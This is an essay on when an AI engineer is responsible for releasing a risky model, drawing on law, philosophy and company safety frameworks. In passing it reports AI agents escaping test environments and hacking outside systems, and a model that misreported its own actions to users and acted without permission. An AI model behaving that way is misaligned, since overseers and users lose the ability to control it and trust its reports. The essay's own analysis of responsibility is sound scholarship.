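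Liang, Schmidt, O'Hara and Perez all knew that their work deceived someone outside the company, and they were convicted even though they were following instructions. Prosecutors did not have to prove that any of them had devised the scheme. But these are fraud cases, so they are a poor guide to how a court would treat an engineer who was careless or took a risk openly. Deploying the model with an honest record of the failed test would not resemble these cases, but telling a regulator that it had passed would be close to what Schmidt did.

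### When a senior position is enough

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American law, an executive can be guilty of a crime without taking part in it or knowing about it, if their position gave them the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and they failed to do so.

The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore one, and wrote to Park about both. He testified that his staff had told him the vice president in charge was dealing with the problem, and that he didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. An officer can still argue that he was powerless to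 prevent the violation, but after the Philadelphia inspection Park had reason to know that he couldn't rely on the people he had delegated the job to.

Judges have occasionally sent people to prison under this doctrine. After eggs from an Iowa company caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, its owner, Austin DeCoster, and his son Peter, who helped run it, pleaded guilty. Prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. Each was sentenced to three months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. One judge in the majority wrote separately that the doctrine requires negligence and that the DeCosters had been negligent.

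Under this approach, a role adds to its holder's liability, and a more powerful role adds more. The British judge advocate in the Zyklon B case also asked about power, but the prosecution in that case had to prove knowledge too. Critics object that a criminal conviction expresses blame, and that it is unfair to convict someone who neither knew of an offence nor intended it. The best reply is that executives accept the position voluntarily, are paid well for it, and can find out things that customers can't. This reply is more convincing for a small fine than for a prison sentence.

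The doctrine applies mainly to food, drugs, medical devices and some kinds of pollution. Congress has not extended it to AI in general, although it could cover an executive whose company sold software as a medical device. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) makes a related proposal for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He worries that agents could commit crimes by hiring people who don't know what they are helping with. Perhaps nobody would be guilty, since neither the agent nor those people may have criminal intent. He would hold developers liable for public harm and systemic risks through corporate governance rules and strict liability offences, which require no guilty intent.

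### Whom the chatbot lawsuits name

Most lawsuits over harm from chatbots are against companies, but several also name individuals. These cases are mostly still at an early stage, so the claims described below are allegations, not findings.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, accuses Altman of speeding up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o while deliberately bypassing safety protocols. It also lists "John Doe Employees 1-10", a placeholder for executives, officers, managers and engineers whose names the family does not yet know. They allegedly took part in, directed or authorised decisions to cut safety testing short, overrode advice to delay the launch, or put engagement ahead of suicide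 prevention. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

This description covers engineers who had some part in those decisions. An evaluator who recommended a delay would be a witness for the family rather than a target. It is less clear whether the description covers an engineer who only ran the shortened tests as instructed. Taking part in a decision usually means more than carrying it out, but the lawyers also accuse the unnamed employees of having "participated in" the compressed testing.

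After her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots play characters. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a federal court let claims about the chatbot's design go ahead in May 2025, and the parties settled before any ruling on the merits. No court therefore decided whether the founders were personally liable.

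In the other suits against OpenAI, the individual is nearly always Altman, and the lawyers rely on his personal participation:

- Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that he personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of safety testing into a week.
- The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, seeks to make him personally liable for reckless and wilful conduct. It alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and benefited from those decisions.
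- The *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), filed in a federal court in Florida in July, alleges that he "personally directed, approved, ratified, or controlled" the companies' material decisions.

Being chief executive does not by itself make a person liable for a company's torts, so the lawyers allege that Altman himself took part. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Face 'Open AI' Trademark Owner's Infringement Claims* (2025) reports that, in a different kind of case, a judge allowed a trademark claim to proceed against OpenAI but dismissed it against Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

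Some recent suits name only companies. Four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in November 2026, after AI agents had escaped from their test environments and hacked outside systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names no individual. The groups want a court order changing how the companies behave, so they have little need to sue a particular engineer.

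None of these suits seems to have produced a ruling that a developer or executive is personally liable for what a chatbot did. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge agreed in February to group 12 suits against OpenAI, and paused them until they had a trial judge. By 1 December there were 33, including the Raines' and one from a family in Lebanon, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict product liability, which requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. Strict liability normally falls on the businesses that make and sell a product, so it would matter less to an individual engineer. A family would probably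 have to prove that the engineer was negligent.

A related federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. His estate brought the suit, and Altman is a defendant. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss it. The ruling concerned overlap with a state court case and did not decide whether Altman had done anything wrong.

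OpenAI's defence in another case shows how hard it could be to establish a duty. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes the company's argument that it could not have known what the 2025 Florida State University gunman was planning, and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. If a court accepts this from a company that can search its users' conversations, an engineer who never saw them will have a stronger argument.

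Legislators have also focused on companies so far. California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, and New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on developers, not their staff. In the United States, prosecutors do not appear to have publicly charged an individual AI developer because a model harmed someone. The closest case elsewhere may be in France, where Paris prosecutors in February 2026 summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, a former chief executive of X, to interviews as managers of the platform. The interviews were part of a criminal investigation that covered sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok.

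### From liability to blame

Plaintiffs choose defendants partly for their money and partly for what they can prove before seeing any internal documents, so these cases don't show that Altman is to blame for what happened and that OpenAI's engineers are not. The Raines' lawyers used placeholder names because outsiders know who a company's chief executive is but usually don't know who ran a particular test.

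Legal liability does not always match moral blame. The DeCosters went to prison for something they did not know about, and a company can owe damages for a defect that no one could reasonably have found. An engineer can also behave badly without being held liable, because the law recognises no duty to the victim or because the case settles. An employer who pays the damages does not take over the engineer's blame, just as a relative who paid them would not.

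Civil courts also aim to compensate victims and to give companies a reason to be careful. These aims may justify making a company pay when no individual there did anything wrong, but they don't justify blaming an engineer who took every reasonable precaution for the injury.

The law on following orders, though, is better evidence about morality. Judges could have excused employees whenever the employer could pay, since the victims would have lost nothing. Instead they kept employees liable and left the cost to indemnity and insurance. That fits the additive view well, because the driver's duty to the cyclist predated the job and the employer could not release him from it.

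Tort law is less helpful for judging wrongs that happen to hurt no one. Suppose the engineer hides the failed test, and every user who gets the dangerous advice ignores it. The engineer has taken the same risk with other people's health as if someone had followed the advice, but no one has an injury to sue over.

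## When may an engineer defer to the company's decision?

Suppose the engineer has disclosed everything, including the failed test, and the panel has approved the model, but the engineer still thinks the release is a mistake. Deploying the model would then be deference, which means acting on the judgement of another person or body instead of one's own. Deference is often sensible, although Kant mocked people who let a physician choose their diet. Airline passengers, for example, don't check the pilot's fuel calculations, and most would be less accurate than the pilot if they did the calculations themselves.

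### Raz on authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the normal reason to accept a body's authority is that people are more likely to act on the reasons that already apply to them if they follow its directives than if they work things out for themselves. An engineer already has reason to protect users and to give them a useful product, and a review panel's task is to weigh those reasons with more evidence and more time.

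Raz also thought that an authority's directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons it covers. He gave the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, whose ruling is supposed to reflect the reasons on each side. If the two people then weighed the ruling alongside those reasons, they would count the reasons twice, and going to arbitration would have had little point.

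This is less submissive than it sounds, because a body can have authority over some people and some questions but not others. Raz suggested that a government's authority over drug safety might not extend to an expert pharmacologist. Similarly, the engineer may know more than the panel about how models fail on medical questions, but the panel may know more about the product's other safeguards and how often the current model gives bad advice. A good release decision needs both kinds of knowledge.

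Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. Another total might be wrong by thousands, but nobody would notice without redoing the sum. Raz left open whether people must follow an authority that has made a clear mistake. He pointed out that an exception for clear mistakes would not undermine authority, since people can spot them without weighing everything again. Courts rely on a similar idea when they ask whether an order was manifestly illegal. If the panel's approval names the wrong version of the model, the engineer can see the mistake without repeating the panel's work.

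A decision can also look clearly wrong to an expert and still be right. Simpson, in *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, describes a move the program AlphaGo made in a 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move shocked the commentators, and Fan Hui, a professional player judging the match, thought it was bad. Later commentary treated it as the move that won the game. Simpson asks whether a military commander should follow a computer's recommendation that looks foolish to her. If she trusts her own judgement, she can defend her decision by accepted standards, but she may give up the better plan.

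AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui and won the first game against Lee Sedol, so there was some reason to trust it. A new review panel may have no such record. But the engineer can ask the panel why it discounted the failed test, and should probably be suspicious if none of its members can explain.

### When a mistaken decision still binds

Raz's argument is about being right more often. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund made the stronger claim that a soldier can have a duty to obey an order to fight even when the war is in fact unjust. He compared the soldier to a jailer who must hold a prisoner convicted in a fair trial, even if he thinks the jury was wrong. If jailers released everyone they believed innocent, trials would no longer decide who goes to prison. Similarly, if a state's political process has properly examined whether a war is just,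 soldiers should not substitute their own judgment for its decision.

Estlund's argument covers only honest mistakes made through a process that is reasonably good at reaching the right answer. The Paris tribunal that tried people without defence lawyers in 1794 would fail this condition.

The argument is weaker when the authority is a company. Citizens can vote and argue about a war, and a defendant can answer the charges, which helps make those procedures fair. The users of a chatbot have no say in a review panel's decision. The engineer agreed to work under the panel, but that agreement can't waive anything the company owes to users. Estlund's requirement that the procedure be good at finding the right answer still applies.

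Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg give a further argument for deference in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. When each member of a group can act alone, the person with the most mistaken view tends to decide for all of them, even if everybody means well.

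The effect grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose each of ten engineers has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that a dangerous model is safe, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can release it, the chance that somebody does is about 65%. Likewise, if any of the ten can block a harmless model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that somebody blocks it is also about 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position talk to one another, or give weight to the fact that the others have not acted.

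This is a good reason for the engineer not to sabotage the release secretly, but a much weaker reason to keep quiet, since telling the panel about a failed test does not by itself determine whether the release goes ahead. Refusing to carry out the release is not usually a veto either, because the manager can ask someone else to do it. An engineer may also be the only dissenter because no one else has seen the result, in which case sharing it may end the disagreement.

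The curse also affects companies. If five companies could each build a dangerous kind of model, the one that most underestimates the danger will probably release it first. An engineer there who defers to the company is then deferring to the most mistaken of the five. So the argument supports deferring to a wider group, such as a regulator or a body that several companies share, more than to one employer.

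### McMahan's objection

The philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects the idea that a fair procedure can make it right to fight in an unjust war. In *Killing in War* (2009), he argues that soldiers on the unjust side kill people who have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. Those people took no part in the procedure that led to the war, and it is hard to see how another country's decision could take away their rights. Many of the soldiers have an excuse because they are young, have been deceived by their government, or face punishment if they refuse. An authority can therefore reduce someone's blame for joining in a wrong without making the act right.

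McMahan also thinks soldiers should be more suspicious than they usually are. A war can rarely be just on both sides and is often unjust on both, so a soldier who knows only that his government has ordered him to fight has no reason to assume that the cause is just. An authority's approval of something is very weak evidence that it is good unless the authority approves good things more often than bad ones.

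McMahan seems right about the victims. If the model harms a user, that user has the same complaint however fair the panel was. But most releases involve a risk of harm, not a decision to kill someone, and whether it is right to take a risk depends partly on the evidence at the time. If a doctor prescribes the best available drug and the patient has a reaction nobody could have predicted, most people would say the doctor acted rightly. An engineer could have a justification of this kind if the panel's approval is good evidence that the model is safe enough, though the panel's rank would add nothing to it.

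### How much an approval tells the engineer

Invented numbers can illustrate how much evidence an approval provides. Suppose that 20% of the models that reach this stage are unsafe, and that the engineer's test flags 80% of the unsafe models but also 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 160 of the 200 unsafe ones and 160 of the 800 safe ones. Half of the flagged models are therefore unsafe, so a failed test raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to 50%.

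Now suppose a panel reviews the models using its own evidence, whose errors are independent of the test's. A careful panel approves 20% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. A lenient panel approves 80% of unsafe models and 95% of safe ones.

| Models, out of 1,000 | Unsafe | Safe | Share that is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Flagged by the test | 160 | 160 | 50% |
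| Flagged, but the careful panel approves | 32 | 144 | 18% |
| Flagged, but the lenient panel approves | 128 | 152 | 46% |

The careful panel's approval lowers the risk from 50% to about 18%, slightly below its level before the test. The lenient panel's approval lowers it only to about 46%, so the engineer has learned almost nothing. Both panels may have the same title, the same experts and the same place in the company, but approval matters only as far as the panel can tell safe models from unsafe ones. A panel that approved everything would leave the risk at 50%.

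Even 18% may be too high. In this group, the careful panel lets through 144 safe models for every 32 unsafe ones, or 4.5 times as many. Releasing them all is better than holding them all back only if one unsafe release is less than 4.5 times as bad as one needless delay. If "unsafe" means that the model sometimes gives clumsy answers, the engineer can go ahead. If it means that someone may die from a wrong drug dose, a week's delay is almost certainly better, unless the model already in service is just as dangerous.

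The purpose of a release matters too. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that the people who approve a system share responsibility for harms they did not foresee. In her view, even if they weighed how likely and severe the harm was, they are to blame if the system served no purpose good enough to justify the risk.

It matters whether the panel saw the failed test. In the same example, the careful panel approves 760 of the 1,000 models, and 40 of those are unsafe. If it didn't know about the engineer's test, it would put the risk that an approved model is unsafe at about 5%. The engineer, who knows about both the test and the approval, should put it at 18%. Suppose an unsafe release is ten times as bad as a needless delay. The panel is then right to approve the model at 5%, but would have refused at 18%. An engineer who defers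 to this approval is not really following the panel's judgement about the risk, because the panel judged the model without knowing about the failed test.

The engineer can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the panel took the failed test fully into account when it put the risk at 18%. If the engineer then raises that figure to about 47% because the model failed the test, they count the test twice, which is the error Raz warned about. It makes sense for the panel's judgement to replace the engineer's own weighing of evidence that the panel has already included in its judgement.

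### Four conditions for reasonable deference

Nobody at a real company knows these rates precisely. An engineer can still find out some things that bear on them, and deference is reasonable roughly when four conditions hold:

1. The panel saw the evidence that worries the engineer.
2. The panel can refuse a release.
3. It sometimes does refuse.
4. The engineer can appeal, and someone will consider the appeal before the release.

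A panel that can't refuse has less reason to look hard for problems, and its approval may mean only that somebody filled in a form. A record of refusals is useful but imperfect evidence of careful review. In the example, the careful panel turns down 24% of all models and the lenient one 8%. But a panel that rejected half of all models at random would refuse more often than either, and its approvals would provide no information about the models. Refusals are the strongest evidence when the panel can explain them and the reasons turn out to be good.

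An appeal matters because evidence can arrive after the panel has met, and because the way a panel combines its votes can produce a bad decision even when its members are sensible. It also gives the engineer an alternative to obeying or acting alone. Having to choose between only those two makes the unilateralist's curse so troublesome.

The four conditions are not quite enough, because a panel could meet them all and still be poor at its job or apply a standard that allows too much risk. If the possible harm is grave, the engineer needs some positive reason to think the panel is good at recognising it.

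### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published procedures for reviewing their most advanced models for very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. The dangerous medical advice in the release example would probably fall outside all three, so an engineer who cited one of these documents would be relying on a review that didn't cover that advice.

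For the harms they do cover, the procedures handle evidence fairly well. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group receives a report on what a model can do and, where necessary, another on the safeguards. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. An engineer could use the summary to check whether a failed test had reached the group. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that structured safety documents should be required before certain training runs continue. These documents would make it easier to see how the reviewers had dealt with a bad result.

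At Anthropic, staff with regular clearance can read the full risk reports, including parts that the public version leaves out. But the company publishes these reports only every three to six months. When it releases a much more capable model in between, it publishes a separate discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. An engineer worried about a test from last week would have to check that discussion or ask about the test.

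The power to refuse lies mostly with executives. OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision. Under its framework, leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms that it can renew, which may discourage them from objecting too often. A board committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in a risk report, but the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review, according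 to a change log from Anthropic (2026).

So the people who study the evidence most closely usually can't stop a release, and those who can stop it also have to think about revenue and competitors. An engineer who says "the panel approved it" should find out whether the panel recommended the release or an executive went ahead without its support, because the second is much weaker evidence.

Appeals are the least developed part, because neither OpenAI's document nor Anthropic's describes a clear way to have a decision itself reconsidered. Any OpenAI employee can raise a concern about a possible violation of the framework or about how the company is carrying it out. Anthropic lets staff report possible violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and gives them a choice of people to report to. These protections are useful to an engineer who thinks someone broke the rules,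 but the engineer in the release example may think the panel followed every rule and still made the wrong decision.

Companies can also change their standards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" hacking abilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to that level. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. The 2025 version had said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, which may make the timing less suspicious. An engineer who trusted the old rules would still want to know what had changed and why.

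### A release that OpenAI refused

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not do so, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers who had tested the model inside the company raised the concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

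In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article, Zeff (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the model because it was worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so the company gave up something valuable by shelving it. Zeff called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

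The decision is good evidence that OpenAI meets every condition except the one about appeals. Someone at the company could refuse a release and did, and the test results had reached the people who made the decision. The decision also shows that OpenAI will refuse a model for faults outside the three areas its framework tracks most closely: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. An engineer at OpenAI who worries about a model that deceives its users therefore has more reason to trust an approval than before September.

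It is hard to say how much more. Even a lenient panel sometimes refuses a model, especially one with obvious faults, so one refusal doesn't show how many unsafe models got through. To estimate that, an engineer would need to know how many models the company has approved, how many of those turned out to have serious faults, and whether anyone warned about the faults beforehand. Outsiders can't easily find this out, but an engineer who has worked at the company for a few years may know much of it.

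## Does responsibility shrink when many people share the work?

Even if the panel was wrong to approve the model and the engineer was wrong to rely on that approval, it may seem unfair to blame the engineer very much for the user's injury. One team chose the training data, another wrote the standard for medical advice, several people sat on the panel, and a manager gave the instruction. Each of them can truthfully say that many others contributed to the injury.

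### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands in government. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find anyone to hold responsible. He thought both usual solutions distorted the idea of responsibility.

One solution is to blame whoever is at the top. Thompson objected that leaders have imperfect control over their subordinates, according to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on his article. Leaders also accept "full responsibility" rather easily, because doing so cuts short the search for who was at fault and may do them little harm. The other solution is to blame everyone equally, or only the organisation, but then an official who protested against a bad policy is judged no better than one who pushed it through.

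Thompson preferred to consider each person's responsibility separately. People are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, adds that it helps to describe the outcome precisely. We may find no one who caused the environmental damage from the Gulf oil spill, but we may find several people who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, no one obviously caused "harm from chatbots", but someone decided what evidence the panel would see.

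Thompson tested the excuses that officials commonly give, and most of them turn out to work only in some circumstances:

- "It's not my job." This can be a good excuse for someone whose post really is far from the decision, such as a cook in the company's canteen.
- "I only gave advice." Somebody else made the final decision, but the adviser's responsibility depends on how much influence the advice had. An evaluator whose report the panel normally follows has a lot.
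- "I didn't know." An executive need not have foreseen the particular blunder. It is enough that blunders of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly.
- "I had no choice." Officials usually still had some choice. Regulators may have had to allow drilling in deep water, but they could still have insisted that the oil companies spend more on safety.

A fifth excuse, that somebody else would have done the same thing, needs more discussion and comes up below.

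Thompson concedes that even if investigators find everyone who made a mistake, the mistakes may add up to much less than the disaster. He suggests giving named people the job of watching how the organisation works and making or recommending changes before something goes wrong. If they neglect that job, it will be clear whom to blame. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it.

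### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were making it harder to hold anyone to account. She described four barriers: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022), she and three colleagues examined how these barriers apply to machine learning.

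The standard example of many hands in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, three of whom died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists some of the causes: software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability, and poor investigation of earlier accidents. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them. The researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person.

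Machine learning adds more people to the work. One group may frame the task and collect data, another train the model, and a third monitor it in use, and they often start from a model that another company built. In March 2023 some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. Sam Altman explained that a bug in an open-source library had caused this, and said that OpenAI felt awful about it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *When AI Moves Downstream*, think he seemed to place the responsibility on the library's developers. That may be a harsh reading of a short post, but OpenAI had chosen to build the library into its product.

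The word "bug" suggests an error that nobody could have helped. Better tools can make it careless to leave in a bug that was once inevitable, but machine learning has also given developers new errors to call inevitable, because statistical models are sometimes wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misses somebody's cancer, the engineers can say that they always expected some errors. If its accuracy then drops well below 94%, they can call the drop a bug. Nobody answers for the harm to the patient in either case, although people decided that 94% was good enough and how closely to monitor the system.

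Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the death but had no intentions. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that AI companies' safety frameworks and recent laws encourage a similar mistake when they describe a model as responsible for its own failures. People supplied its data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for testing it. They would still have to answer for those choices whether or not future AI systems could be moral agents.

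Ownership without liability is the software industry's habit of claiming strong property rights over its products while disclaiming responsibility for what they do. A company may refuse to let independent auditors examine a system, citing trade secrets, and then deny liability in its terms of service.

These barriers mostly make it hard for outsiders to find out who was at fault. They don't show that nobody was. A journalist may never learn which people knew about the failed test, but the engineer already knows, so the engineer can't use the journalist's difficulty as an excuse.

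### A small part in a large harm

The engineer might argue that one person among a thousand has about a thousandth of the blame. The philosopher Derek Parfit replied to this kind of argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can notice, but by the end the pain is severe.

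The torturers then change their method. Each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the harmless torturers and thought they were acting just as wrongly as before. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself.

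Software changes often have small effects on many people. Suppose an engineer's change causes one extra dangerous answer in every million conversations. No user could detect the difference, but if the product handles 500 million conversations a day, the change causes 500 extra dangerous answers a day.

Parfit's principle doesn't specify which acts belong in the set. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in the wrong it commits or the harm it causes, whether or not their own part made a difference. His main example is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, so the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent, but each crew intended to do its part in the raid.

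Kutz's principle may seem to implicate far too many people, since the canteen cook and the payroll clerk also intentionally help the company operate. Other philosophers insist that accomplices must make some difference, even if only by affecting what the main wrongdoers do. This requirement would excuse many people in peripheral roles.

It helps to ask what each person took part in. Dresden's bombers knew they were helping to burn a city, whereas people who work on a chatbot mean to help make something useful. A researcher who improved the model's grammar a year ago took part in building it, but not in the decision to release it despite a failed test. The manager, the engineer and any panel member who knew about the result took part in both. So Kutz's idea can explain why a small contribution doesn't excuse the engineer, without implying that the grammar researcher is an accomplice.

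Some of these people may still deserve much more blame than others, but the size of a person's contribution is a poor guide to how much blame they deserve. Thompson gives the example of an oil executive whose failures did less to cause a disaster than the actions of workers on the rig. If the executive neglected a duty, it can be right to name him as one of the most important causes anyway.

### "Someone else would have done it"

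The manager could have asked another engineer to deploy the model, and that engineer would probably have agreed. This is often true in large organisations, because people in similar posts are interchangeable. Grodzinsky and colleagues note that some developers of an open-source deepfake tool gave much the same reason for thinking their own part insignificant.

Thompson points out that if this excuse works for one engineer, it works for everyone else who could have done the job. Then no one is responsible, although the excuse assumes that somebody else would have been. He therefore changes the test for causation so that an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other acts that were enough to produce the outcome. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway, but it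 would be absurd to conclude that neither killed him.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, a chemist in poor health with a family to support, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague says that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without those scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

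If only consequences matter, George should apparently take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons would progress more slowly. Williams thought this left out something important: each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what others do. If George refuses and the other man speeds up the research, that is the other man's doing. Williams also thought it unreasonable to ask George to set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better consequences.

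Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to counting consequences, but in a 1975 paper he warned that people say "it makes no difference" far too readily. A refusal may encourage other people to refuse, and going along with one thing may make it easier to go along with something worse. Finding a replacement may also take time. If the engineer's refusal delays the release by three days, someone may use those days to look at the failed test.

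Glover had a separate answer for harms that are too small to notice. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Later, to ease their consciences, they each take one bean from every bowl instead, and the villagers go just as hungry. Glover thought each bandit should count the tiny losses he causes, which add up to a hundred beans, or one whole lunch.

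If someone else would do the work anyway, a developer's refusal may not prevent a harm. That is relevant to whether refusing is worth the sacrifice, but it does not show that causing the harm is permissible. If ten contract killers are competing for a job, the victim may be certain to die, but the one who accepts the money and shoots is still a murderer. Likewise, an engineer who falsely tells users that the model passed every test has deceived them, even if a colleague was ready to send the same message.

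Replaceability matters more when a release is risky but honest, because whether it is right to take the risk depends partly on the likely results. According to Wikisum, Thompson, like Applbaum, took the excuse more seriously when someone else would have done worse. His example was Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed in his post to keep it from a more willing man.

People who argue that they are replaceable also tend to apply the argument only to the harm they do. Parfit imagined four people who can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. One of the four could instead save ten other people elsewhere, and a fifth person is ready to take his place. He should save the ten, since the miners will live either way. An AI researcher who thinks "if I leave, someone else will build it" should consider whether someone else would also do the good work that seems to justify staying.

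### "The company is responsible"

The engineer might say instead that the release was the company's act. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents that can bear responsibility themselves, partly because an organisation's judgements can differ from those of most of its members.

Three reviewers vote on whether a model's tests are adequate and whether its safeguards are adequate. The majority decides each question, and the company releases the model only if both answers are yes.

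| Reviewer | Are the tests adequate? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three reviewers approve the tests by two votes to one and the safeguards by the same margin, so the company releases the model. But two of the three think the company should not release it, and they would have voted no if asked that question directly.

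Neither method is clearly better. Suppose each reviewer answers each question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If a model has adequate tests but inadequate safeguards, the reviewers release it about 9% of the time when they vote on the two questions separately and about 7% of the time when they vote directly on the release. If both are adequate, they release it about 80% of the time with separate votes but only about 70% with a direct vote. The direct vote is more cautious but holds back more good models, so whoever chose between the methods made a decision about safety, perhaps without realizing it.

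List and Pettit think an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess the evidence about its options, and controls which option it takes. Many companies seem to meet these conditions. Porter and colleagues, who think a company's moral agency reduces to that of its members, could answer that the three reviewers' votes and one person's choice of voting rule explain the whole decision. That is true, but "the company thought the model was ready" still can't mean that most of its reviewers thought so.

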